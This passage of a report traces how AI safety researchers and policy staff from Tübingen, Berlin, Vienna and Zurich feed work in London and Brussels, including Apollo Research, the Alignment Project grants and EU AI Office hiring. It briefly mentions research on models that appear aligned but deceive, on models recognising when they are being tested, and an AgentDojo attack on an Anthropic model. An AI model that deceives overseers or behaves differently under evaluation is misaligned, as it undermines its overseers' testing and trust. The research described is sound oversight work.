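Governments also nominated experts to comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Germany nominated Antonio Krüger, who heads the research centre DFKI. The experts gave only technical feedback and the report makes no policy recommendations, so Krüger's role didn't give Germany a say over British policy. The report may have had more influence on Germany, since Krüger called for a German safety institute after the 2026 edition came out.

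The informal reviewers included Hobbhahn, KIRA's Anton Leicht and the Delft computer scientist Roel Dobbe. Dobbe, a prominent Dutch critic of the writers' priorities, thinks talk of extinction distracts from existing harms.

The 2026 report has a section on each of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. The Code came out seven months earlier, so it can't have drawn on this edition. The two probably overlap because Bengio and Privitera worked on both, and because both drew on the same research and the same series of government summits.

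### From a doctorate in Tübingen to Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn earned two bachelor's degrees, a master's and a doctorate in Tübingen. His doctorate, from 2020 to 2023, was about making a statistical approach to machine learning faster and was not directly about safety. In July 2022 he received $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside the doctorate, according to the grant record *Marius Hobbhahn*. Leon Lang in Amsterdam also turned to AI safety with outside funding during a doctorate on another subject.

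Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in London in May 2023. In *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023), he described Apollo's main concern as strategic deception, in which a model appears aligned but is not. Apollo planned to look for this by testing models' behaviour and examining how they work internally.

Soon after its founding, Apollo partnered with the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. Germany had no comparable body at the time. Apollo's tests have since appeared in the safety documents that companies publish with new models. The Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven examples, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These examples show that the companies used Apollo's tests, but not that they changed a model because of them.

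Hobbhahn called Tübingen "by far the best place to learn about AI in Germany" and told the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he had learned many of the foundations for his current work there. The city gave him a broad technical education and access to many researchers, but the money for his move into safety and Apollo's first government partner both came from elsewhere.

The Code may now increase demand for companies like the one he founded in London. Under a chapter written partly by Germans in Brussels, signatories should involve independent evaluators in testing before release or explain why they haven't.

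### British money for research in Tübingen

The UK AI Security Institute also supports research without requiring researchers to move. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from the Alignment Project, which total £27 million and average about £450,000. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded.

One of these grants pays for the three Tübingen groups' joint work on test awareness. No grant exceeded £1 million, so this one provides at most £100,000 a year for each of its five researchers over two years.

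The results could help the British institute, which needs to know whether models recognise its tests. DE-AISI and the AI Office can use the tools the Tübingen researchers publish. The Code already lists a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk, but companies need a way to measure it.

Some of the money comes from outside Britain. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes are also backers. The programme is not a permanent source of income for Tübingen. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

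Britain's research agency ARIA is another backer. It is also linked to Prague through Nora Ammann, who worked for ARIA and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Jan Kulveit's group. Her two roles made it easier for ideas to pass between ARIA and the group, but that doesn't show that ARIA changed its research because of the group's argument.

### The links compared

The table brings together the clearest examples. It isn't a census, and it probably favours well-known people and successful projects.

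| Person or text | From | To | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Berlin | London | 2019 | Moved its headquarters |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Tübingen | London | 2023 | Co-founded Apollo Research, whose tests AI companies use |
| Matthias Samwald | Vienna | Brussels | 2024–2026 | Co-wrote the Code's safety chapter, then joined the scientific panel |
| Marietje Schaake | Netherlands, via Stanford | Brussels | 2024–2025 | Co-wrote the safety chapter |
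| Daniel Privitera | Berlin | Brussels and London | 2024–2025 | Co-wrote the safety chapter and led the writing of the international report |
| AgentDojo | Zurich | London and the United States | By 2025 | Government testers used it to attack an Anthropic model |
| Nora Ammann | Prague group | ARIA | By 2025 | Co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, with no known effect on ARIA |
| Philip Fox and Antonio Krüger | Germany | London | 2026 | Helped to write and review the international report |
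| Alignment Project grant | London | Tübingen | 2026 | Five research posts for two years |
| Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko | Tübingen | Brussels | 2026 | Joined the scientific panel |
| Design of the British institute | London | Brussels and Berlin | 2025–2026 | The Code's authors recommended its hiring methods, and Germany took it as a model for DE-AISI |

Experts also move from Brussels to the region. Jimmy Farrell, for instance, worked on the AI Act at the European Parliament before joining the Swiss think tank Pour Demain.

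### Lawyers to Brussels, researchers to London?

Brussels makes laws and London tests models, but recruits don't divide neatly into lawyers and policy staff for Brussels and technical researchers for London. Most of the AI Office's safety unit is technical, and in July 2026 EU Careers (2026) advertised for specialists to build and run tests of general-purpose models. Privitera and Fox came to the British-backed report from a policy think tank.

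Policy experience seems to count for more in the AI Office's management. Matthieu Delescluse, who became head of the safety unit in December 2025, had two decades of it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). But the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor at Oxford.

Pay and citizenship probably matter more than profession. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, and that hiring took months, during which some candidates found other jobs. The British institute could pay more, and for many technical posts it could hire people of nearly any nationality. At least two people had left the AI Office for the institute that year, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way.

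The Commission generally requires its staff to be EU citizens. That rules out most Swiss researchers, and it would rule out Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko unless they also hold an EU passport. The scientific panel partly makes up for this, because the Commission can get advice from the two while they keep their jobs in Tübingen. It is unclear how many of the AI Office's staff come from the region, because the Commission's published totals sort them by task.

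Whether the region loses when someone leaves depends on what would have happened if they had stayed. Apollo's jobs are in London, and its junior staff gain much of their experience there. But Hobbhahn might not have found a government partner in Germany in 2023, and as a member of the panel he now advises on rules that apply in Germany. Samwald, Privitera and the Tübingen researchers have influenced work in Brussels or London without leaving, so the region loses only some of their time.

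Losing people to London may matter more now that Germany has its own institute, DE-AISI. It needs people who can test frontier models, and London has been hiring them since 2023. A Tübingen graduate who wants to do this work for a government can now apply in Berlin, though the job would probably pay less.
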